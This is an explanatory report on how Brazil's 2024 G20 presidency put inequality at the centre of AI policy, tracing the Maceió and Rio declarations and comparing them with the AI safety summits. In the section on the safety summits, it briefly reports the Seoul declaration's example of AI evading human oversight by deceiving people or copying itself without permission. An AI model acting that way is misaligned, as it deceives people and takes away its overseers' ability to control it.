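# Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency and its inclusion-centred AI agenda

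## How Brazil came to put inequality at the centre of AI policy, 2019 to September 2024

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members account for about 85% of the world's economic output and about two-thirds of its population. The presidency passes to a different member each year. Brazil held it from December 2023 to November 2024, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made inequality the main theme, including in the G20's work on artificial intelligence (AI). Brazil's inclusion-centred AI agenda focused on who can build, use and govern the technology, and who gains from it. Digital ministers adopted a declaration on these lines in Maceió on 13 September 2024, and leaders adopted another in Rio de Janeiro on 18-19 November.

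G20 governments had discussed AI for years before that. Their first principles on the subject mentioned inequality in one clause among many, and Brazil made it the title.

### How a G20 text comes about

The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the country that holds the presidency has a good deal of influence over what the others discuss. It sets the priorities, hosts the meetings and writes the first drafts. The previous and next presidents, India and South Africa in 2024, help it as part of a group called the troika.

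The G20 works along two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run one. The other, the Sherpa Track, is named after the leaders' personal envoys, or "sherpas", and covers digital policy. In its Digital Economy Working Group, which the G20 set up in 2021, officials negotiate the digital ministers' declaration. *Brasil bets on digital inclusion to reduce inequalities* (2024), from the presidency's news service, G20 Brasil, describes the last stage of the 2024 negotiations. Officials met in Maceió for three days of talks on the draft and its annexes, and ministers came at the end of the week to adopt the result. The draft also drew on side events and technical reports from earlier in the year. The leaders' declaration then draws on the whole year's work. India's Press Information Bureau described the 2023 summit as bringing together the reports of all the working groups and of the engagement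 groups, the unofficial bodies through which business, unions, think tanks and others send in recommendations.

Every G20 member has to agree to the text that ministers issue jointly. When the digital ministers met in Bengaluru, India, in 2023, Russia rejected a paragraph on the war in Ukraine. The G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) therefore includes that paragraph only as the chair's summary, while the rest counts as the agreed text of all members. A presidency can raise almost any subject, but any member can keep wording out of the agreed text. Brazil's 2024 speeches and seminar papers did not need this agreement, so they could be much blunter than anything ministers would sign.

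G20 declarations are not legally binding. Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, sorted 28 international AI initiatives by how firmly they bind their members, from treaties and laws to statements of position, and placed the 2023 G20 leaders' declaration among the statements of position. Outside researchers check whether members keep their promises, but the test can be easy to pass. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, looked at the leaders' promise to promote international cooperation and further discussions on governing AI, and gave all 20 members they assessed full marks. A verbal affirmation could count as promoting cooperation, and the evidence for Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility. G20 promises to "promote" or "encourage" something may therefore put little pressure on members.

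### What the G20 had said on AI before Brazil

The trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019), meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, adopted the G20 AI Principles. They took them from a recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and stated that the principles were non-binding. There are five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
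- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Those who develop and use AI should work towards "reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities", according to the first principle in the annex that the G20 (2019) attached to the statement. The ministers also warned of "new digital divides" and saw a need for capacity building, meaning help for countries to gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions that AI requires. Inequality was therefore part of G20 work on AI before Brazil's presidency. However, the 2019 ministers did not develop the principle further, and their section on AI began with innovation, investment and the adoption of AI by small firms.

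Later presidencies mostly added detail. As Raina and Batra recount, leaders at the 2020 Riyadh summit acknowledged a collection of national policies that put the principles into practice. In Rome in 2021, the leaders turned to small firms and start-ups, after the digital ministers noted that the benefits of digital technology were spreading unevenly across and within countries.

The next substantial text was the leaders' declaration from New Delhi in September 2023. Three weeks earlier, at Bengaluru, the digital ministers had worked on digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), security and skills. Their main text has no AI policy and mentions AI only near the end, where the ministers welcomed Brazil's plans for the following year. The leaders' declaration took over the ministers' results on digital infrastructure and security nearly item by item,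 but it also has a paragraph on AI with no counterpart in the main Bengaluru text, so negotiators seem to have added that paragraph at the leaders' level.

In that paragraph, G20 leaders listed the matters that responsible AI must address, including human rights, transparency, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. They promised to work together to "equitably share its benefits and mitigate risks". They also committed to reaffirming the 2019 principles and sharing information on uses of AI, following a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that also takes account of risks, and promoting responsible AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The leaders did not mention there who owns the computing power or the concentration of the industry in a few firms and countries, the two subjects that became the core of Brazil's case.

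### From a topic to a theme

Brazil's digital agenda and its inequality agenda began separately. The Bengaluru text of August 2023 already has the four topics that Brazil planned for the working group:

- universal and meaningful connectivity
- artificial intelligence
- information integrity and trust in the digital environment
- digital government

Information integrity means people can get timely, reliable, diverse and accurate information. João Brant, the Brazilian government's secretary for digital policies, later said that the subject had never been on the G20 agenda before. AI appeared in the list without qualification.

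On 19 September 2023, Lula da Silva (2023), in *Speech by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva*, told the UN General Assembly that if one word had to summarise the world's challenges, "it would be inequality". He named three priorities for Brazil's G20 presidency: social inclusion and the fight against hunger, sustainable development, and reform of global governance institutions. The presidency's motto was "Building a Just World and a Sustainable Planet". He criticised misinformation and platforms that undercut labour law, but did not mention AI.

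By April 2024 the working group's AI topic was called "Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Sustainable Development and Inequality Reduction". Officials also saw an opportunity in India, Brazil and South Africa chairing the G20 one after another. Daniel Cavalcanti of Brazil's communications ministry told G20 Brasil that the aim was to use these consecutive developing-country presidencies to introduce a growth agenda that would serve both rich and emerging economies.

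### Lula's argument

Lula made the case in three speeches in 2024. He gave the fullest version on 13 June in Geneva, at the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that brings together governments, employers and unions. In *President Lula’s statement during the launch of the Global Coalition* (Lula da Silva, 2024), he said that the benefits of AI must reach everyone and not only "the same countries that always get the better part". Otherwise, he argued, AI would reinforce existing hierarchies between countries, cultures, classes and sexes. His reasons were that a third of the world's people are offline and more have only a poor connection, many languages barely exist in digital form, computing power is unevenly distributed, and a handful of companies compete for everybody else's data and attention. He added that technology had widened horizons in earlier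 industrial revolutions, but workers had to struggle to democratise its use.

Lula went beyond his script and called for an AI project of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), according to Brasil de Fato's *At the ILO, Lula advocates taxing the super-rich* (2024). That line is missing from the official transcript.

The next day he was a guest at the G7 summit of rich democracies in Italy. The Brazilian Report (2024) quoted his demand for intergovernmental governance of AI "in which all States have a seat", and for AI that "also has the face of the Global South". He repeated both points to the UN General Assembly on 24 September, eleven days after the Maceió meeting. The Portuguese text, the UN's *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2024), describes an "oligopólio do saber" (oligopoly of knowledge), with unprecedented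 concentration in the hands of a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries. He wanted an "emancipatory" AI that respects human rights, protects personal data and serves peace instead of war.

There are two independent arguments here. The first, about distribution, is that computing power, data and profits are becoming concentrated in a few places, and that the gap will grow without public action. The second, about representation, is that rules for AI lack legitimacy unless every state helps to write them. The G20 is an odd place to make the second argument, because most states have no seat of their own in it. Lula was in effect using the G20 to argue for a larger forum. He hoped to craft a framework for governing AI at the November summit, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva seeks to lead push*.

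In the same September speech, he described a weakness of the larger forum, telling the General Assembly that the Pact for the Future, which its members had just adopted, had been hard to approve and was limited in scope. He said governments were going round in circles between feasible commitments and insufficient results. A body with a seat for all 193 UN members would presumably have the same difficulty with AI.

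### The Brasília seminar and the national plan

Brazilian officials had worked out the details in the spring. On 17 April 2024 the science ministry held a seminar in Brasília with support from several engagement groups and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The chair's summary, the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, covers six topics: access to infrastructure, digital sovereignty, ethics and social impact, skilled people, governance and regulation, and cooperation among countries. It records a side event and did not commit the G20's members to anything.

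Infrastructure came first. According to the summary 80% of data centres are in developed countries, and the gap is wider still for high-performance computing. The figure carries no source and no definition of a data centre, so it is better to read it as a sign of the imbalance than as a measurement. Participants feared that developing countries would become "mere data exporters", which supply the raw material for AI and then depend on large foreign technology companies for the finished product. They discussed several remedies:

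- public investment in computing
- sharing of machines and knowledge between industry and universities
- voluntary technology transfer
- models in languages other than English

Brazil alone has some 274 indigenous languages, and speech recognition systems cover such languages badly.

The second large subject was digital sovereignty, a country's ability to decide for itself on its digital infrastructure, data and rules. The participants identified four lines of work for developing countries: training people, governing data, investing in computing, and regulating platforms. They also raised risks, including deepfakes, terrorist use of AI and the emergence of general-purpose systems. But they wanted governance to address the positive aspects of AI for societies "rather than only preventing the negative ones".

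The seminar summary contrasts futuristic, highly connected, "super intelligent" and very expensive AI with AI "focused on real needs" such as farming, medical care, disaster management and lower emissions. This is sensible advice on what a country with a small budget should buy first, but it is less accurate as a description of the technology. The summary also lists drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate models among the uses of generative AI, which is the expensive kind, with funding of about 10 billion dollars, up from 50 million in 2014. If the expensive general models turn out to be the ones that meet real needs, a country that leaves them to others will become more dependent, which is the outcome the seminar aimed to avoid.

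The remedies were also narrower than the language about the Global South might suggest. The participants called for robust AI infrastructure "across all G20 countries", but most of the poorest countries are not individual members of the G20. The African Union, a member since 2023, represents many of them.

Domestic policy was moving in the same direction. Luciana Santos, the science minister, told the seminar that the government had begun to review its national AI strategy in order to build up a Brazilian AI industry. At the president's request, officials were also debating an expansion of the country's computing infrastructure. On 30 July 2024 the government presented a Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan titled "AI for the Good of All". It proposed spending about 23 billion reais (roughly 4 billion US dollars) up to 2028 on projects including one of the world's most powerful supercomputers,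 Portuguese language models, training, and better public services. The plan gave Brazil's diplomacy some domestic backing, though it did nothing directly for poorer countries.

### What unions, civil society and business asked for

Four engagement groups wanted considerably more than the G20 had ever agreed to. On 10 September 2024 the C20 (civil society), L20 (labour), T20 (think tanks) and W20 (women) launched the São Luís Declaration. T20 Brasil's *São Luís Declaration* (2024) explains that the name comes from the north-eastern city where both the working group and a T20 conference on AI had met in June. Engagement groups usually send in their recommendations separately. These four issued a joint text because they expected their demands to carry more weight together, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

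In the 18-point *São Luís Declaration*, the C20, L20, T20 and W20 called for regulation based on people's rights as well as levels of risk, so that people could contest automated decisions. Companies would have to publish human rights impact assessments for high-risk uses, open their systems to external audits and give qualified researchers access to data. On work, the groups asked for collective bargaining, shorter hours without loss of pay, and fair wages for the people who label training data, often in very precarious conditions. They wanted aid budgets to help pay for developing countries' participation. They also called for intellectual property reform, arguing that data which large companies hold as trade secrets stifle innovation and make AI systems impossible to explain.

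The groups' main institutional proposal was a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The panel would work with the UN and be based in a country of the Global South. The groups also addressed safety. They cited the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, as one of the texts they were building on, and asked developers to report the capabilities and limitations of advanced models.

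The B20, the business group, did not sign. It had handed over its own recommendations in Maceió on 9 September, according to G20 Brasil's *Civil society document advocates technological innovations for social transformations* (2024). Like the four other groups, it wanted more infrastructure and rules that work across borders, but its other aims were different. It wanted to bring small firms online, harmonise cybersecurity and data protection standards, and invest in research. Fernando de Rizzo, who chaired the B20's digital task force, presented AI as a way to raise efficiency and create new businesses. The B20 asked for responsible use of AI, but the reported recommendations include no labour guarantees, aid funding or change to intellectual property. The two sides were close to opposed on data. The B20 wanted it to move more freely between countries, while the other groups wanted safeguards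 against "private capture" and a share of the benefits for those who supply it.

Both texts came late in the negotiations. On 9 September Ambassador Luciano Mazza de Andrade, who represented the working group, said that negotiators had almost finished the main framework and that the remaining differences were mostly over details. Any influence the groups had on the ministers' declaration must have come largely through meetings earlier in the year, such as those in Brasília and São Luís.

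## What the Maceió and Rio declarations say, September to November 2024

The digital ministers of the G20 (2024) adopted the Maceió declaration, titled "Digital Inclusion for All", on 13 September. It has 27 paragraphs and four annexes. Unlike the Bengaluru text of the year before, it has no paragraph attributed to the chair alone, so every member, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed to all of its text on AI. The Brazilian G20 Presidency (2024) dealt with Ukraine and Gaza in a separate statement, noting that some members wanted the G20 to take up these conflicts and others thought it was the wrong forum.

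How much the ministers agreed to depends on the verbs in the declarations. When they "commit" to something, they promise to do it themselves. When they "call for" or "encourage" it, they ask for action without saying who will take it. They can "welcome" a document without adopting its recommendations, and "acknowledge" signals even less support. The weakest verbs are "presented" and "introduced", which describe papers from the presidency that the other members did not endorse.

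### The AI chapter

The ministers began by saying that AI may be a catalyst for growth and sustainable development if it is safe, secure and trustworthy, and if people apply it responsibly. They reaffirmed the G20's 2019 principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. They also acknowledged two UN General Assembly resolutions, one on AI for sustainable development and one on capacity building.

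The firmest promises are in paragraph 19, where ministers committed to AI policies that are risk-based, human-centric, "development-oriented" and "innovation-friendly", and to further discussions on AI and inequality. A government could claim to have such policies whether it regulates AI strictly or barely at all.

Paragraphs 20 and 21 are closest to Brazil's own concerns. Ministers saw a need to narrow the gaps within countries and between developed and developing ones. They wrote that AI systems with a global reach should try to reflect many languages, cultures, races and regions. Developers need varied and representative datasets to achieve this, and without such data their systems may entrench discrimination. The same worry about languages had come up at the seminar in Brasília. The ministers did not say who should collect or pay for the data.

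The ministers then warned that AI could widen digital divides, and called for cooperation on capacity building, joint research and technology transfer. The transfer was to be "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", so no company or government has to hand anything over, and the owner of a technology can set a price and conditions. The participants in Brasília had also asked only for voluntary transfer, so this wording was not much weaker than their request. The ministers added that developing countries in particular should be better able to build expertise, use data and computing power, and benefit from open-source software and open data. They set no budget or deadline, and made no institution responsible for the work.

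The Maceió declaration does not include the scientific panel from the São Luís Declaration. Ministers instead looked forward to a report from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. They also took note of the engagement groups' work and named six of the groups, but not the unions' L20.

At least one rich member, Germany, praised the declaration. Volker Wissing, its digital minister at the time, saw it as an important step towards a global understanding on regulating AI, according to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*. That description is generous, because the text contains no new rules. Wissing also backed Brazil's effort to promote the use of AI in the Global South, which mattered more to the presidency.

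### Annex 4 and the readiness toolkit

Ministers welcomed annex 4, a short paper on the resources that countries need for AI. It has seven findings:

- Most G20 members and invited countries are building institutions for AI policy.
- There are important gaps in the use of AI resources for sustainable development.
- Few G20 countries can say accurately what they spend on AI research, though the sums seem substantial.
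- Countries differ in their capacity for innovation, as measured by publications, citations and patents.
- Safe and trustworthy AI is becoming a cornerstone of national strategies.
- Most countries have programmes for digital skills and are bringing AI into schools and universities.
- Countries need policies on the gender gap and on AI's relationship with the environment.

The annex attributes three recommendations to the Brazilian presidency: countries should exchange policies so that their rules work together; invest in technology, infrastructure and education, with targeted support for low- and middle-income countries; and develop flexible governance frameworks that favour innovation. The members welcomed the paper, which is weaker than making the recommendations jointly.

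The G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024) states the same findings and recommendations more bluntly. Brazil's science ministry and UNESCO wrote this much longer report with NIC.br, a Brazilian internet body. The declaration says only that the presidency "presented" it. The two documents differ mostly on the points Lula had made in his speeches.

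| Subject | Toolkit (presented by Brazil) | Annex 4 (welcomed by ministers) |
|---|---|---|
| State of the industry | "concentrated markets", led by a few big corporations and countries | "not all countries have access to key enabling resources" |
| Infrastructure | gaps in data centres, cloud services and computing capacity | gaps in "the deployment of relevant AI resources" |
| Research and patents | "an important concentration" | differences between countries |
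| Help for poorer countries | equitable access to datasets and computing power | stronger "AI-related resources" |
| Rules | regulation to ensure "digital and AI autonomy" | "innovation-friendly" governance frameworks |

Neither document shows who asked for the changes, but they all go in the same direction. The agreed text omits the concentration of the industry and the word "autonomy". Annex 4 still aims to improve countries' capacity "to determine their own digital and AI future", which describes digital sovereignty without using the term.

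The toolkit is a questionnaire combined with statistics. Its authors adapted a UNESCO method for checking how ready a country is to develop and use AI ethically, and added questions on how technology and skilled people are distributed. It covers six dimensions:

- national policies and strategies
- infrastructure
- research and education
- law and regulation
- society and culture
- the workforce

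Seventeen G20 members and seven guest countries responded. Fifteen of the 17 members had a national AI strategy, and the other two were writing one. The report is presented as an initial assessment and is not intended to rank countries.

That caution is justified, because some of the infrastructure figures are poor. The toolkit counts 2,626 data centres in the United States, 353 in the United Kingdom, 176 in China and 127 in Brazil. These counts come from an online directory and do not reflect the size of each site. They put China behind Canada and India, which is hard to believe as a measure of capacity. For supercomputers, the toolkit gives China 383 and the United States 171, and cites the TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 most powerful machines. Those two figures add up to 554, so they cannot both come from one edition of the list. The toolkit is therefore a weak basis for measuring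 inequality in computing power, though it may well be as great as Brazil argued.

### AI in public services

The second UNESCO-backed product is the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Mapping the Development, Deployment and Adoption of AI for Enhanced Public Services* (2024). Ministers described it as a report "introduced during the Brazilian presidency". It draws on answers from 17 G20 members and six guest countries. India, Mexico, South Africa and the European Union are not listed as respondents. India chaired the G20 immediately before Brazil, and South Africa immediately after.

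All the G20 members that replied, except the African Union, reported using AI. Governments most often used it for general public services, followed by public order, social protection and education. They mainly aimed to make internal work more efficient and respond to citizens more quickly. In France, a language model summarises legislative proposals for parliamentary notes. Canada uses machine learning to find employment insurance reviews that will not change the outcome of a claim, which saves officers' time. Brazil's federal audit court has its own writing and analysis assistant, ChatTCU, and Turkish ministries use chatbots to answer questions about health services.

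The governments described their own systems, which the authors did not evaluate. Nearly all the respondents had a national strategy that addresses equity, but few had comprehensive ways to assess and reduce the risks to marginalised groups. That is probably the most useful finding for an agenda about inequality, because social protection is among the most common uses of AI in government, and the people who depend on it have the most to lose from a wrong decision.

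### Information integrity

In G20 Brasil's *For the first time, the fight against disinformation will be part of* (2024), the presidency announced the chapter on disinformation as the first of its kind in a G20 ministerial declaration. Ministers wrote that AI and other new technologies had dramatically changed the speed, scale and reach of disinformation and hate speech, and that economic incentives made the problem worse. They also stressed that platforms need to be transparent and responsible.

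This chapter contains the declaration's most specific standards for AI. Systems that personalise, moderate or generate content should be transparent, "auditable and accountable", and people should oversee them. Ministers thought technical standards for tracing the origin of content might help users recognise AI-generated material. They did not ask for auditable systems in the AI chapter, so the auditing standard does not cover AI that sorts job applications or benefit claims.

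Annex 3 sets out five areas for government action: public resilience, support for independent sources of content, transparency and research, better governance, and incentives for companies. On AI, it suggests that independent researchers should have access to data from AI systems as well as platforms. It also suggests that governments should encourage digital companies to publish how they check their products for human rights risks. Both ideas resemble demands in the São Luís Declaration. However, the annex protects "industrial secrets", a protection the São Luís groups had wanted to loosen. Ministers encouraged countries to follow the annex, but described its contents as examples.

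Two months later, the leaders kept part of this chapter in the Rio declaration (G20, 2024). In paragraph 29, they repeated the warning about AI and disinformation and promised that they "will work with" platforms, where ministers had only said they would "seek to". But they dropped the clause about economic incentives and did not use the term "information integrity" anywhere in their declaration. Brazil's first on information integrity was therefore at ministerial level only.

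### What Rio inherited from New Delhi

Three of the Rio declaration's 85 paragraphs form its section on AI, which is in the chapter on reforming global governance rather than the one on social inclusion and hunger. The leaders' promise to use digital technologies to reduce inequalities appears elsewhere, in paragraph 29, which is mainly about connectivity, digital government and platforms.

Paragraph 77 of the Rio declaration contains the main policy on AI. Much of it comes from the declaration that G20 leaders adopted in New Delhi 14 months earlier.

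| Point | New Delhi, September 2023 | Rio, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | AI "promises prosperity" and a larger digital economy | the same sentence |
| Purpose | AI "for the public good" | AI "for good and for all" |
| Standard | "responsible" AI | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI |
| Issues to address | a list from human rights to data protection | the same list, plus data governance |
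| Regulation | leaders "will pursue" a "pro-innovation" approach that takes account of risks | leaders "will seek to promote" a "pro-innovation" approach that limits risks |
| Benefits and governance | share benefits equitably and continue discussions on international governance | the same promise, plus a need to include the voices of developed and developing countries |
| United Nations | no role mentioned | a role "alongside other existing fora" |
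| Digital divides | not in the AI paragraph | a call for cooperation and capacity building for developing countries |
| Principles | the G20's 2019 principles | the same, plus UNESCO's recommendation |
| Sustainable Development Goals | a promise to promote responsible AI for them | a mention of sustainable development in the sentence on the UN |

Even the phrase "for good and for all" comes from the heading of the New Delhi paragraph. The promise to share AI's benefits equitably, the line in the Rio text that sounds most like Brazil's theme, also comes from that paragraph. Raina and Batra had already given every member the full score on the sentence containing that promise, so repeating it added no new obligation.

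The change in the wording on regulation is small and ambiguous, because "seeking to promote" an approach is weaker than "pursuing" it, but "limiting" risks is stronger than taking them into account. Brazil's presidency kept the "pro-innovation" label, which unions and civil society had not asked for.

Brazil's presidency added the UN, the voices of developing countries, and the only reference to divides between countries to the leaders' paragraph on AI. These additions are much milder versions of Lula's arguments about representation and distribution. The leaders recognised a role for the UN only alongside other forums, which leaves the OECD, the G7 and others free to continue their own work. They did not mention the concentration of the AI industry in a few companies and countries. The presidency's own short summary, G20 Brasil's *G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders’ Declaration* (2024), lists the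 alliance against hunger, the climate task force and the call for governance reform as achievements, but does not mention AI.

In paragraph 28, on culture, leaders also called for stronger global engagement in discussions of copyright and of AI's effects on rights holders. They did not say whether AI companies should pay for the works they use to train their systems.

### AI at work

Paragraph 78 is about workers, and most of it comes from another ministerial meeting. On 25 and 26 July 2024 the labour ministers of the G20 (2024) met in Fortaleza, in north-eastern Brazil. The leaders took over three of their passages almost word for word:

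- AI offers workers many opportunities but also poses risks to their rights and well-being.
- Countries need to close digital divides and protect fairness, privacy and security.
- Technology works best in the workplace when employers listen to workers' observations, so companies should consult them.

The leaders added respect for intellectual property, the existing target of halving the digital gender gap by 2030, and a promise to promote responsible AI for health, education and women's empowerment.

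The leaders also welcomed the labour ministers' decision to establish guidelines for AI at work. In Fortaleza, the ministers had wanted these guidelines to focus on preventing algorithmic discrimination and bias, but the Rio declaration omits that focus. It also omits the ministers' warnings about surveillance, heavier workloads, and biased systems for hiring, pay and promotion, as well as their promise to work towards protecting the people who prepare training data for AI, often across borders.

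The Fortaleza declaration closely matched what workers had asked for, according to *G20 LEMM Declaration aligns with trade union demands* by TUAC, the trade union body that advises the OECD. The match is less close on AI. The L20 (2024) had asked the labour ministers for regulation "beyond ethical guidelines or codes of conduct" and a right for unions to negotiate over the introduction of AI. It instead got a plan for guidelines, and encouragement for companies to hold "social dialogue and other forms of consultation".

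In *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchet (2024) credited the L20 and the G20 Social Summit, a large civil society meeting in Rio, with bringing AI ethics and social dialogue into the leaders' text. The L20 could have influenced the wording, because it had put its demands to the labour ministers. The Social Summit's debate on AI came too late to have introduced the key sentences, which were almost four months old when it took place alongside the leaders' meeting in November. Blanchet also wrote, incorrectly, that the leaders' declaration cites a human rights declaration by Mercosur, the South American trade bloc.

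### What happened to computing power

Brazil's most concrete demand was for access to computing power and technology, and it shrank at each stage. At the Brasília seminar in April, participants talked about sharing machines as well as knowledge. The G20 Digital Economy Working Group turned this into a toolkit recommendation that low- and middle-income countries have equitable access to datasets and computing power.

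Paragraph 21 of the Maceió declaration still covers computing power, but the aim is now to enhance developing countries' own ability to harness "data and compute resources". Ministers did not propose that those who have such resources share them. They kept technology transfer in the text, on the owner's terms.

In paragraph 77 of the Rio declaration, leaders reduced the list to "inclusive international cooperation and capacity building". Computing power and open-source software do not appear in the declaration. Leaders kept voluntary technology transfer, again on mutually agreed terms, but put it in paragraph 30, which is about research and innovation in general. They listed it with exchanges of researchers, shared research facilities "as appropriate" and scientific assistance to developing countries. They also acknowledged a need to reduce global inequalities in access to science and technology.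 A government could cite that paragraph in support of sharing AI technology, though the leaders did not make that connection.

Some of the omissions are explained by limited space, since leaders had to cover wars, debt, climate and health in the same document. Leaving something out did not cancel what their ministers had agreed. But the leaders endorsed other ministerial results by name, including a declaration on tax cooperation and a set of principles on energy transitions, and never mentioned the Maceió declaration. On digital policy, they looked forward to more work by the Digital Economy Working Group and to discussions in a high-level initiative or task force on AI under South Africa's presidency.

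## How the agenda differs from that of the AI safety summits, 2023 to 2026

The British government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1-2 November 2023, a month before Brazil took over the G20 presidency. It focused mainly on severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024, four months before the G20 meeting in Maceió. Many governments were therefore negotiating about AI in both forums at once.

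### Where the texts differ

The governments at Bletchley were most worried about what the most advanced models might do, whereas the ministers in Maceió were worried about inequality. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), ministers gave two examples of severe risk: AI might help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

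| Point | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Maceió and Rio, September and November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" from frontier AI | "widening digital divides" |
| Systems covered | "highly capable general-purpose AI models", and some narrower systems | "current and frontier AI models or systems" | AI in general, "including Generative AI" |
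| Who took part | 28 countries and the EU | leaders: ten countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| Remedy | "safety testing" and evaluations | risk thresholds and "credible external evaluations" | "capacity building" and "voluntary technology transfer" |
| Institutions | a research network on "frontier AI safety" | cooperation between "AI safety institutes" | none, though leaders looked forward to a possible "Task-Force" in 2025 |

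The first row gives the central harm in each agenda, which is not always the one mentioned first. The Bletchley text begins with AI in areas such as housing, employment and justice, and mentions risks there before discussing frontier models. In the Maceió declaration, disinformation comes before the chapter on AI.

AI companies had a much larger part in the safety summits than business had in the G20's negotiations. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Brazil, China and India were not in that group. The same ten countries and the EU then signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Inviting developers makes sense if the aim is to test their models, but less sense if the worry is that they already have too much power.

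The safety summits also did more to build institutions. By May 2024 several governments were setting up or expanding AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and leaders in Seoul wanted to link them in a network. Scientists had also published an interim international report on the safety of advanced AI. These commitments were not legally binding either, but they assigned work to specific people, while the G20 offered a toolkit and further discussions.

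The G20's AI agenda resembles that of the safety summits more in vocabulary than in content. In Maceió, the G20 ministers wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase also found in the title of a 2024 UN resolution they acknowledged. The leaders at the Seoul summit used the same phrase and cited the same resolution. But the 27 paragraphs of the Maceió declaration contain nothing on frontier AI, catastrophic harm, loss of control or model testing. The ministers came closest to these subjects with their auditing standard for AI that shapes the information people see. The G20 leaders in Rio used the word "catastrophic" once, about the humanitarian situation in Gaza. A government could read "safe" as covering severe risks, but neither G20 declaration requires it to.

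The safety summit texts covered inclusion more than the G20 texts covered severe risk. At Bletchley, governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. In Seoul, inclusivity was one of three priorities, alongside safety and innovation, and ministers wanted the benefits of AI to be "shared equitably". But the UK government, one of the hosts, led with thresholds for severe risks rather than inclusion in its press release at the end of the Seoul summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

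### Which texts Brazil joined

The two agendas came from overlapping groups of governments, not rival camps. Brazil and 14 other G20 countries, including the United States, China and India, endorsed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which warned of catastrophic harm. These countries made up most of the governments behind that declaration, and a year later they agreed to a G20 text that contained no such warning.

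| Text | Brazil | India | South Africa | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Paris, 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Seoul is the exception in Brazil's record, because Brazil joined neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement there. Its absence from the declaration means little, since only a small group signed, but its absence from the statement is more noticeable because India, Indonesia, Mexico, Kenya and Nigeria all joined. The published lists do not show whether Brazil declined, was not invited or sent nobody, so they are not evidence that it opposed work on severe risks.

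### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows a marked shift in emphasis from the earlier summits. Its first priority is to make AI accessible "to reduce digital divides". Participants also stressed an urgent need to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build capacity.

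The signatories of the Paris statement wanted to avoid "market concentration", a subject missing from both the Maceió and Rio declarations. On this point the statement is closer to Lula's speeches than anything the G20 agreed. The signatories also addressed AI's risks to information integrity, a term the G20 leaders had left out in Rio.

The Paris summit statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risks ready before the Paris summit, but the statement contains no thresholds.

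Brazil signed, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's (2025) list. Unlike Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, it was not among the nine founders of a new platform for public interest AI, which was to support work on data, computing power and skills.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris summit's declaration, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. Both cited concerns about national interests and regulation, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). Vice President J.D. Vance complained in Paris about "hand-wringing" over safety, so the American refusal was hardly a defence of the Bletchley agenda.

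### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country. Fortune (2026) reported that many participants hoped it would give middle powers a way to shape AI, so that a handful of American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers, including Brazil, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, but not South Africa.

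Governments reached this wide agreement by accepting a weak text. In it, they write of "democratizing AI resources" and recognise the importance of affordable access for all countries. But they only "take note" of the main results, such as a charter on spreading AI and a collection of successful uses that others can copy, and describe these as voluntary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments.

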